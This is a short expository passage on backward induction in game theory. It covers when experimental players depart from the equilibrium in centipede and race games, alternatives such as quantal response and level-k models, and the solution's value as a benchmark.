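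That last result suggests that the payoffs matter. If all players can gain by departing from the backward induction solution, with practice they may only learn that others depart from it too. In the American chess tournaments, first movers who passed earned about eleven times what they would have earned by stopping, so the equilibrium was a bad forecast and would have been bad advice. When one player's gain is another's loss, players don't have this reason to depart from the solution, so it is safer to assume backward induction, though inexperienced players may still make mistakes in a long game.

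Where these conditions fail, a modeler can use quantal response, level-k or limited foresight instead. These models need an estimate of how often people err or how far they reason, and such estimates have not carried over well from one game to another. Backward induction needs only the payoffs and the order of moves, so it can give a definite prediction for a game nobody has played yet.

Backward induction is worth keeping as a benchmark even where it predicts badly. Johnson and colleagues could measure how much robot opponents and training changed bargainers' offers only because they knew what a selfish player who reasoned correctly would offer. Quantal response approaches the backward-induction solution as mistakes become rare, so a modeler can start from that solution and ask how many mistakes would change the prediction. In the four-move Caltech game, one unexpected pass in seven is enough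 to change it. In a race game, no number of mistakes by the opponent makes it wise to give up a winning position, so a modeler who sees a player do so can conclude that the player has not solved the game.
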